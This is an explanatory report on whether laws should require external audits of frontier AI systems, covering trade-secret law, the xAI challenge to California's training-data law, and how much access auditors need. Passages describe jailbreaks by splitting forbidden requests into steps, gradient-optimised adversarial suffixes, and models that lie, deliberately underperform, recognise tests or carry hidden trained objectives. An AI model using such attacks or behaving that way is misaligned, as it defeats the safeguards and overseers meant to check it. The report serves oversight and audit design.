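# Mandatory external audits of AI systems: whether the law should require them before release, and when

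## What is an external audit of an AI system?

In an external audit of an AI system, an independent outsider examines the system, or the company that developed it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The practice comes from older industries. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) lists financial services, cybersecurity, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation among the fields where outsiders already check whether companies comply with a policy, a standard or a law.

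The case for auditing AI is that the people who build a leading model know how they trained it, what they tested and which results worried them, while customers, insurers, investors and governments know mostly what the company has chosen to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that publishing more cannot close this gap by itself, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An auditor reads the confidential material and gives everyone else a conclusion they can rely on.

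### The parts of an AI system

Conventional software consists of instructions that people wrote, and a reviewer can in principle read them to work out what the program will do. A modern AI model instead learns from examples, called training data, which may be text, images or sound. Engineers still write source code to train and run the model, but that code doesn't specify how the model will answer a question about chemistry. The answer depends on the model weights. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples.

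Users rarely interact with a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some of this software blocks harmful requests and answers, and some lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer. The same model may therefore be fairly safe in one product and risky in another, so an auditor has to state whether the conclusion covers the model or the system.

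Developing an AI system takes several steps, which often overlap. Staff first collect and clean the training data. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds until they are satisfied with the results. Engineers then add the surrounding software. At this point the company's own employees may start using the model, even if the public never sees it. Release means making the model available to outsiders, through an app, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or as weights that anyone can download. Developers update the system after release, for example with further training, new tools and new sources of information.

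Two of these steps, internal use and updates, are particularly difficult for auditors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders see least during internal use. Updates make findings out of date, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

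### Audits, tests, internal reviews and inspections

The terms for checking AI systems have no settled meanings. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of the field for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) found that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for checks against a company's voluntary commitments and keep "audit" for more formal work, typically against legal obligations. In September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* This matters because a company could truthfully announce an "independent assessment" after a contractor had spent one afternoon asking a chatbot questions.

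A model evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do or tends to do. It produces facts, such as a score on a set of virology questions. An audit assesses such facts, along with records and interviews, against a criterion. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood, makes nearly the same distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. Under this distinction, the dangerous-capability tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR are evaluations, while METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic counts as an audit. According to Bogen, METR has cautioned that its evaluations for AI companies do not amount to meaningful oversight.

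People disagree about whether one organisation should do both jobs. Buck thinks the jobs need different skills and expects that outsiders should supply only a small share of the facts behind an overall judgement of risk, with the company reporting the rest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and, at the highest level of assurance, to be able to rule out deception by the company. The main question is how far to trust the company's own facts. An auditor who gathers no facts independently can catch bad reasoning and missing records, but would struggle to catch a test result that was quietly left out.

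An internal review differs from an external audit in who controls it. Large companies often arrange their checks in three layers: the product team manages its own risks, a compliance or risk team oversees that work, and an in-house audit team examines both. In-house auditors have excellent access, but the company sets their budget and decides what happens to their findings. Hiring an outsider does not entirely remove the company's control. Bogen describes three common categories of audit, which are first-party (self-assessment), second-party (by reviewers under contract to the company) and third-party (by reviewers with more distance), but notes that the line between the last two is blurred. A reviewer's independence depends on who picks the systems and the questions, who controls publication, and whether the reviewer hopes for more work from the company.

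Two audits of hiring software show how much the terms of the contract matter. HireVue, which sells video-based job assessments, hired the audit firm ORCAA and published the report behind a legal agreement. The report did not disclose how much the company had influenced its wording. Pymetrics, a competitor, opened its system to academic researchers, who made the contract and the audit protocol public. The company paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and it could remove proprietary information from the findings but not otherwise edit them. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest. Reviewers with no tie to the company, such as journalists, avoid that criticism but can usually test only the public product, after its release.

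In a government inspection, officials enter under legal powers, and the state can act on what they find. Not every government test is an inspection in this sense. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute agreed to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but Bogen rated the arrangement only moderately independent because the relationship looked collaborative and the parties did not disclose the details. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments have trouble retaining specialists and keeping pace with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an approach, now being tried in California, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify the companies' claims about those practices.

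Governments can also require companies to hire private examiners. After the US Department of Justice accused Meta of running a discriminatory system for housing advertisements, a settlement required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to check its compliance reports against agreed metrics. Meta could propose the reviewer, and the government could accept the choice or ask the court for a different one. A law requiring external audits would work in much the same way.

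### What an audit can ask

The most obvious question is what the model can do, for instance whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading models, describes three uses of outsiders here:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own tests. Outsiders may rerun them, which can expose scoring errors or results that hinge on the exact wording of a prompt. They may also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a high score in microbiology is not the same as an ability to build a weapon.
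- **Robustness** means that outsiders apply methods of their own, including attempts to break the safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means lending the developer expertise or extra hands.

Only confirmation and robustness resemble auditing; a specialist who helps a company design its tests is closer to a temporary colleague. The Forum's account doesn't cover broader auditing or compliance with regulation, and it presents outside work as a complement to internal processes. It also describes developers choosing the time and depth of each engagement, a choice that a legal duty would at least partly remove.

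A compliance audit examines the company rather than the model, and checks whether it did what the law or its own published rules require. For severe risks, a company's own rules are usually in its safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing those risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Homewood and colleagues describe how an auditor could break the framework down into individual controls and look for proof that each one exists and operates, using organisation charts, internal reports, staff interviews and, in the most thorough version, monitoring systems and code. This is the easiest kind of audit to carry out because the criterion is fixed in advance. But a company can easily game an audit against its own rules by promising little.

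In an adequacy assessment, the auditor addresses that weakness by judging whether the safeguards are good enough. This requires standards from outside the company, and those for AI are still underdeveloped. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities do not yet exist, so much depends on expert judgement. Reviewers can at least check the company's reasoning for common errors, such as treating the absence of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none.

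Bogen adds that narrow questions with a defined pass mark tend to lead to action, while open-ended inquiry is better at finding harms that nobody had listed. A compliance audit is fairly narrow. An adequacy assessment has to be broader, because the most serious gap in a set of rules may be a danger its drafters never considered.

### An imaginary chatbot

Suppose three teams of auditors visit a company called Marlow, which is about to release a chatbot. Marlow's safety framework has three rules: staff must test whether the final version of every model can help with biological weapons, the head of safety must approve each release in writing, and only named employees may copy the weights. Marlow also says publicly that the chatbot gives a novice no significant help in making such a weapon.

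| Question | Criterion | What the auditors examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Marlow's public claim about biological weapons | Marlow's test results, a rerun of the same tests, and new tests of the auditors' own | Pass |
| Did Marlow follow its rules? | The three rules in the framework | Test logs, model versions, signatures, access records, interviews | Fail |
| Are the rules good enough? | Outside standards, rivals' practice and expert judgement | The framework itself, the dangers it covers, the design of tests and safeguards | Fail |

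The first team tests the final version and finds nothing to contradict Marlow's claim. The second team discovers that Marlow's staff had tested an earlier version, before the last round of post-training, and that nobody repeated the tests. The model happens to be harmless in this respect, but Marlow did not know that when it scheduled the release. The third team objects that the framework has no rule for cyberattacks, although the chatbot can write and run code, and none for internal use, although employees have worked with an unfiltered version for two months.

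A year later, the results could be reversed. Marlow now follows all three rules with a more capable model, so it passes the compliance audit. However, its tests consist of single, direct questions, which the model refuses. Auditors obtain a forbidden answer by splitting the request into small, innocent-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this weakness in real systems. Marlow therefore fails both the audit of what the model can do and the audit of whether its rules are sufficient. In both years, it could accurately advertise that independent auditors had examined its chatbot, but customers would learn very little from this unless they asked which question the auditors had tried to answer.

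### Whether to require audits, and when

Whether the law should require audits at all is a separate question from when the duty should apply. The second question covers both when the audit takes place and which developers and systems are subject to it.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet it by signing a contract on the last day of the year, and then release several models before the auditor reported on any of them.

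Legislators who make audits compulsory must still choose between audits at fixed intervals and audits triggered by an event, such as the start of internal use, a release, a major update or a serious accident. They must also decide whether the duty applies to a handful of companies with the most capable models or to a much wider group. The type of audit affects what is practical. A yearly compliance audit might suit many developers, whereas a full adequacy assessment before every release would strain even the largest. A person can consistently support compulsory audits and oppose any rule that makes a release wait for the auditor's report.

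## Why do companies resist disclosing their code, and what would disclosure show?

Before legislators decide when an audit should take place, they have to decide what a company must disclose and to whom. They could require it to publish its source code, weights or training data, or to show them only to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. These two requirements are easy to confuse, but a strong argument against one may barely apply to the other.

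### Why publication destroys a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and California's own statute, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner does not need to register it, and the protection has no fixed end. The law protects the secret only against theft, broken promises and similar misconduct. A rival who works it out independently, or by taking apart a purchased product, may use it freely.

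Publication therefore ends trade secret protection. A patent, by contrast, gives an inventor exclusive use of an invention for about twenty years in return for publishing it. Copyright stops a rival from copying a program's text but not from using its methods. A company that had to post its training code online would keep the copyright but lose most of what a competitor would have paid for, such as the settings that stop a long training run from failing or the shortcuts found after months of failed experiments. Competitors would still know these methods even if a court later ruled that the company should never have had to publish them.

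*Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by Elon Musk's AI company xAI in the lawsuit discussed below, argues that disclosing details of its training data would help its rivals. In xAI's example, a developer building a model for legal work might collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, as everyone does, but also from less obvious places. A rival that learned of those places would collect the same material. xAI also argued that the size of a dataset would show rivals how much data they lacked, and that the cleaning methods would show which data the company thought worth keeping. To protect this information, xAI makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements, limits each employee to the datasets the job requires, withdraws access when a project ends and stages mock break-ins. It argues that companies would not spend so much on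 new methods if a state could then give the results away.

This is an advocate's account, but its economic point is sound. Firms with the skill and computing power to use a developer's code gain the most from reading it, and very few members of the public have that skill or computing power.

### Thieves and attackers

Publishing a model's weights could also make misuse easier. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch for misuse or close an account. They can also train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers accept these risks and choose to publish their weights. A legal duty would require publication even for models that their developers consider too dangerous to share.

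Access to a model's weights also helps attackers find prompts that get past its safeguards. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, worked with models that anyone could download. With the weights, they could calculate how changing each piece of a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, and so improve the prompt step by step. This produced strings of odd-looking text that made a model comply when added to a harmful request. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose weights were secret. Publishing a safety filter would give attackers a similar advantage, because they could test attacks on a private copy until one got through, without the company seeing the failed attempts.

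Secrecy is hard to maintain even without a duty to publish. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. It recommends reducing the number of people with access, advice that applies to auditors as much as to employees.

### What the trade associations told legislators

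TechNet (2023), a coalition of technology executives, raised both commercial and security concerns in a policy framework for the federal government. It wrote that any audit requirement must protect proprietary and trade-secret information, take account of what is technically feasible, and not jeopardise the safety systems of AI services. A legislature could try to write an audit law that meets these conditions.

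In 2026, Illinois debated SB 315, which makes the largest frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. Lawmakers amended the bill to add, among other things, protocols for protecting proprietary information, as Schweikert reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). TechNet, a trade association, still objected, and its representative told the committee that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice (2026), another trade association, asked legislators to remove the audit provisions. Its testimony concerned missing standards, vague terms and cost, not trade secrets. CTA, which represents the consumer technology industry, warned of a shortage of qualified auditors, and CCIA (2026), a computer and communications industry group, asked for a veto on practical grounds.

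OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, though they have as much to hide from competitors as any company in the field. They may have done so for their reputations or to avoid a stricter law, but their support suggests that two leading developers thought they could accept a confidential audit. The trade associations' remaining complaint, that nobody has settled what a good audit is, would be just as strong if AI companies had no secrets.

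### Forced disclosure as a taking of property

In the United States, companies can also object on constitutional grounds. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research on the safety of its pesticides to get approval to sell them. In 1978 Congress changed the rules so that the agency could publish much of this research and use it when judging rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that publication could be a taking of Monsanto's property only for research submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. Before 1972 there was no such guarantee, and after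 the 1978 change Monsanto knew the terms and could decide whether the right to sell was worth disclosing its research. Even for research submitted between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could only seek compensation, not stop the agency from applying the law.

Companies cite *Monsanto* because it recognises trade secrets as property. Governments can cite it too, because a company has a weak claim if it handed over the information for a legitimate public purpose, in exchange for a benefit, and under rules it knew in advance. The Court also observed that owners lose the right if they disclose the secret to people who have no duty to protect it, which implies that they keep it if the recipients have that duty.

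*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more favourable to companies. Massachusetts had required tobacco makers to report the ingredients of each brand, in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, struck this down as a taking. The state argued that the companies had accepted the condition by choosing to sell cigarettes there. The lead opinion rejected this argument because permission to go on selling a lawful product was not the kind of special benefit that Monsanto had received. An AI company could make the same argument against a state that required publication as a condition of doing business. But the ruling binds courts only in the First Circuit, and most leading US developers have their headquarters in California.

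### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The first major test for AI was California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to post on their websites a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law does not require developers to publish source code or weights.

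xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, and cited both *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris*. It argued that a trade secret consists in the right to exclude others, so that a law forcing it into the open takes the whole property at once, and California offered no compensation. It added two further claims, that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment and that its terms are too vague.

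On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives his reasons. He accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had written about AI companies in general and had never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI came closer on free speech, where the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win, but this is less than the likelihood required at this stage. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training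 data.

The company appealed. Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The duty to publish remains in force, and the constitutional claims are unresolved because the appeal concerns only temporary relief. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts nevertheless fear that the ruling could undermine other existing and future transparency laws.

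Bernal's decision supports mandatory publication less than it may seem to. xAI lost its property argument because it did not identify a specific secret, which a company can fix by describing one to the court under seal. Source code and weights would be far easier to identify than the general character of a dataset, so a law that compelled a developer to publish either would face a much stronger version of xAI's claim.

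The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both complied by publishing their summaries. OpenAI's describes its data in broad groups: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. These descriptions are of little use to a rival or to anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe. The company drafts the public document itself, and has to make it vague enough to protect the company but detailed enough to inform readers.

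### Source code in trade agreements

Trade negotiators have written a version of the objection into international law. Some governments had required foreign companies to reveal source code before selling software, and exporters suspected that the code would reach local competitors. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, none of the three countries may demand access to source code that belongs to a person from another member country, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

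Under an exception in the article's second paragraph, a regulator or court may still require the owner to make the code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that this does not affect the code's status as a trade secret. The negotiators thus distinguished, roughly, between publishing code and auditing it confidentially.

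The article would restrict AI audits only in limited cases. It protects foreign owners, so it does not stop Illinois from imposing duties on an American developer, though it could matter if Canada imposed similar duties on the same company. It does not mention model weights. The exception covers regulators and courts, so a law requiring foreign developers to show their code to a private auditor before every sale would be less certain to comply than one letting a regulator demand the code for a particular examination. The CPTPP, an older agreement among Pacific countries, has a similar ban with no express exception for regulators, although it covers only mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure. Governments have since grown warier of such clauses. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for one in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave room for domestic regulation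 of technology, and the EU has given its authorities the power to demand source code in some cases.

### What a reader of the code would learn

Seeing the code of a modern AI model is only partly useful. Suppose, for example, that a lender's program scores each applicant by the formula *a* × income (in thousands of dollars) + *b* × years at the current address, and rejects anyone who scores below 50. Ana earns $60,000 and has lived at her current address for two years. Ben earns $30,000 and has lived at his for twenty years.

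| Weights | Ana's score | Ben's score | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 | 61 | 40 | Ana |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 | 34 | 55 | Ben |

The code is identical in both rows. Someone who had read every line but did not know *a* and *b* could not tell which applicant would be refused. A large language model has billions or more of these numbers, and none has a label like "income". The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and it would look much the same for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Publishing the weights as well would let people run and test the model but, unlike with the lender's formula, they could not tell how it behaves by reading the numbers.

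*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is neither sufficient nor always necessary for holding an automated system to account. Machine learning is one reason disclosure is insufficient, but the problem also arises with ordinary software. Experts miss faults in programs they have studied closely, and computer scientists have proved that no general method of analysis can determine how every possible program will behave. Testing covers only a fraction of the possible inputs. Readers also need some assurance that the published code is the code the organisation ran.

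Disclosure is also not always necessary, because an organisation can prove things about a program without showing it. It can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal that keeps the program hidden but would reveal if another were later substituted. It can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a particular decision came from the sealed program. An applicant refused a loan could check that the lender had used the same rule for everyone without learning the rule. Kroll and colleagues were writing about decisions such as loans and visa lotteries. Such proofs require far more computation for a large language model, and they would show that the company ran the sealed model, not that the model is safe.

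Auditors sometimes need code, because much of the software around a model consists of ordinary instructions that do what they appear to do. This software screens out harmful requests, selects the training data, and calculates the rewards that shape the model's behaviour in post-training. The software that runs the safety tests is perhaps the most useful to an auditor. If a company's test program counts every answer it cannot classify as a refusal, the model will look safer than it is, and readers will be unable to detect the error from the published score.

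The New Jersey case *State v. Chun* (2008) shows what experts can find in this kind of software. Drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device that the police used for evidence, and wanted to see its code. The manufacturer, Dräger, at first resisted, citing trade secrecy. Eventually two outside software firms, one working for the defendants and the other chosen by Dräger, examined the code under the supervision of the state's Supreme Court.

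They found a fault in how the program stored readings. The device took two breath samples, and a third if the first two readings were too far apart. In some three-sample tests, the program tried to store more readings than its allotted memory could hold, and could then report the wrong result. The defendants' experts also criticised the general quality of the programming, but the court did not think this made the readings unreliable. It accepted them as evidence on conditions that included correcting the fault, recalculating the affected results and recalibrating the devices more often. Testing might never have exposed the fault, because it appeared only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

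In *Chun*, a few specialists read the Alcotest's program and the court learned what was wrong with it, but Dräger kept the code secret from the public. Supporters of open code sometimes treat the case as a victory for transparency despite this. The case is also a limited guide to AI. Programmers had written every rule in the Alcotest, so the experts could in principle trace any reading back to a line of code. With a chatbot, they could trace the output of the filters and test software this way, but not the model's answers.

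### Which objections reach a confidential audit

A company would lose its trade secret if its code were published, but not if it showed the code to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Companies already share their secrets with hundreds of employees who have signed such agreements, and xAI cited those agreements as proof that its data was still secret.

The constitutional objections are weaker against an audit requirement, but they don't disappear. *Philip Morris* and xAI's suit against AB 2013 both concern disclosure to the public. In his ruling on AB 2013, Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly from laws that make it report to the government. He said the first kind generally faces the strictest test unless the speech is commercial. A company might instead argue that the state is forcing it to let outsiders in. In *Cedar Point Nursery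 v. Hassid* (2021), which xAI also cites, the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. But the Court added that safety inspections will generally not be takings when they are a condition of a licence or permit. An audit requirement with no licence attached fits that exception less clearly, so a company could challenge it, though its case would start out weaker than xAI's.

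The security objection still applies to audits. Every auditor with access to the weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack, whatever the contract says. The risk depends on whether auditors take copies away or work on the company's own machines, and on whether they need the weights at all to answer their question. A published audit report could also reveal a weakness to attackers before the company fixes it. In Illinois, developers may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (DLA Piper, 2026).

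Companies also have reason to worry that an auditor who has seen how they train their models may later audit a competitor or go to work for one. The courts offer only limited help. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the suit for the second time in June 2026, on the ground that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft. An audit law would need its own rules on whom auditors may work for afterwards, since a company that suspects a leak may never be able to prove it.

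One of the industry's arguments supports audits. xAI told the court that consumers care much more about how a model performs than about technical details of its training data, and that only competitors could use those details. If that is right, the public has little use for the files themselves but needs someone to test the model and check the company's account of it. Some researchers, however, argued in a brief supporting California, summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. For instance, a model may score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. An auditor could check for that in confidence, without the company publishing a list of its sources.

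## How can an auditor see enough without making secrets public?

A confidentiality agreement limits what auditors may repeat, but it doesn't settle how much the company has to show them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full argument for showing auditors a great deal. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, and so learns only how the model handled the questions somebody thought to ask. White-box access opens the weights and the calculations inside the model, and grey-box access gives a partial view of them. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to the company's training methods, code, data and internal test results. An auditor with more access can attack the model harder, look for the cause of a failure and choose better questions.

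Each deeper level of access to an AI system exposes more of what the company wants to hide from its rivals, so legislators need to know what each level lets the auditor learn.

### Questioning the model

An auditor with an ordinary customer account can find out how the finished product behaves today. That would have been enough to catch the failure at the imaginary company Marlow in its second year, when its chatbot answered a forbidden request that auditors had split into small steps. But the product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits can leave an auditor with too few answers for reliable statistics, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Customer accounts also exist only after release, when the public is already exposed to any danger the auditor finds.

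Before release, a company can give auditors the model with its filters switched off, or a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse. This is still black-box access, but it shows roughly what a thief, or an attacker who had beaten every safeguard, could get out of the model. Auditors can also compare the filtered and unfiltered versions to estimate how much protection the filters add. They can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent, because a better prompt might have brought it out. Charnock and colleagues also note that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to carry out a real cyberattack.

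Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If auditors can read this "chain of thought", they can often tell whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed, and whether it had identified the task as a possible test. The reasoning is useful evidence, but it is an incomplete record of the computation that produced the answer.

Companies can give auditors slightly more access by revealing the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who reads only the answers would need tens of thousands of them to measure that rate, but one who also sees the probabilities may need only a few. However, these probabilities can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who used them to reconstruct details of a commercial model's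 size and design.

### Looking inside

White-box access also gives auditors the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Auditors can then calculate attacks, as Zou and colleagues did with downloadable models, instead of guessing at them. They can also briefly train the model on a task it had seemed unable to do. If it becomes good at the task, most of the ability was probably there already.

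In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much such access helps. They trained small neural networks as automatic auditors and varied each auditor's access to the model's internals, the amount of data it could collect, and its size. They repeated the experiment for three auditing jobs.

The first task was to estimate whether a simple prediction program treated two groups of people differently on average. Collecting more answers cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, given a reasonably large auditor network, while looking inside the program cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because an auditor can see a difference between average answers in the answers themselves.

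Access mattered far more when the auditor had to catch a cheating developer. In this test, the developer sometimes replaced the program's real answer with its answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues graded the auditors on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the answers got 0.5, no matter how many they collected. Auditors who had access to the program's raw scores and inner layers averaged about 0.69.

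The last job was to spot lies told by four large language models, and here a small amount of access went a long way:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no inner layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one inner layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one inner layer | 0.98 |

Deeper layers added almost nothing on average, although one of the four models was an exception. These results suggest that a law shouldn't demand the same access for every audit. An auditor of a hiring system may need only more queries, and an auditor who suspects a chatbot of lying may get most of the benefit from access to a single layer, without holding the weights.

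But the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues had trained them on lies the models were told to tell. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. More access sometimes made the results worse. An auditor with full access to a model may therefore still misread it.

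### Records and people

Marlow's most embarrassing failure in its first year was that its staff had tested an earlier version of the chatbot and never repeated the tests. The second team found this in the test logs and could not have found it by questioning the model. Auditors who want to rerun a company's tests also need the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a near-identical version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that exact repetition may be impossible when a test relies on sensitive intellectual property or on infrastructure the company cannot safely share.

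Training records show what the developer rewarded, which data it used and whether that data included the test questions. They may also show an auditor what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in an auditing game, in which teams tried to discover an objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. The game doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

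The minutes of a release decision, reports of past incidents and interviews with staff let an auditor check whether managers followed the safety framework when it was inconvenient. An engineer may mention a warning that was never recorded. These sources are weakest when the company intends to deceive, because it can leave things unwritten and coach staff before interviews. It could also secretly train a second model. To detect that, Brundage and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which auditors track how the company used its chips and look for large amounts of computation that can't be matched to a known project.

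Auditors need time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues note that the private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week may be enough to run standard tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones when a result looks odd.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report can rarely tell how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

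| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor assumes | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
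| AAL-3, high | Several years without a break; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company may be trying to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion; tampered chips; hidden flaws in the cryptography |

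At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of one system, read its chain of thought, switch filters on and off, and receive a limited set of documents. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no sign that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they also get grey-box access, samples of logs and records of decisions, and they interview staff across the company. They repeat some of the company's own tests, which can reveal whether it reported only its best results.

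At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any area of concern. They follow training runs and releases as they happen. At AAL-4, several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test the hardware for tampering and use records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control, and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

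In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year, provided that the industry invested in common methods and in ways of protecting its secrets. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they called both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, that a company counts as leading if, in the past year, it produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

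The drawback of this recommendation is that AAL-2 audits rely on companies being honest, and those closest to the frontier have the strongest motive to hide a bad result. An AAL-2 audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picking, which may well be more common than fraud, but it would be a mistake to present it as protection against fraud.

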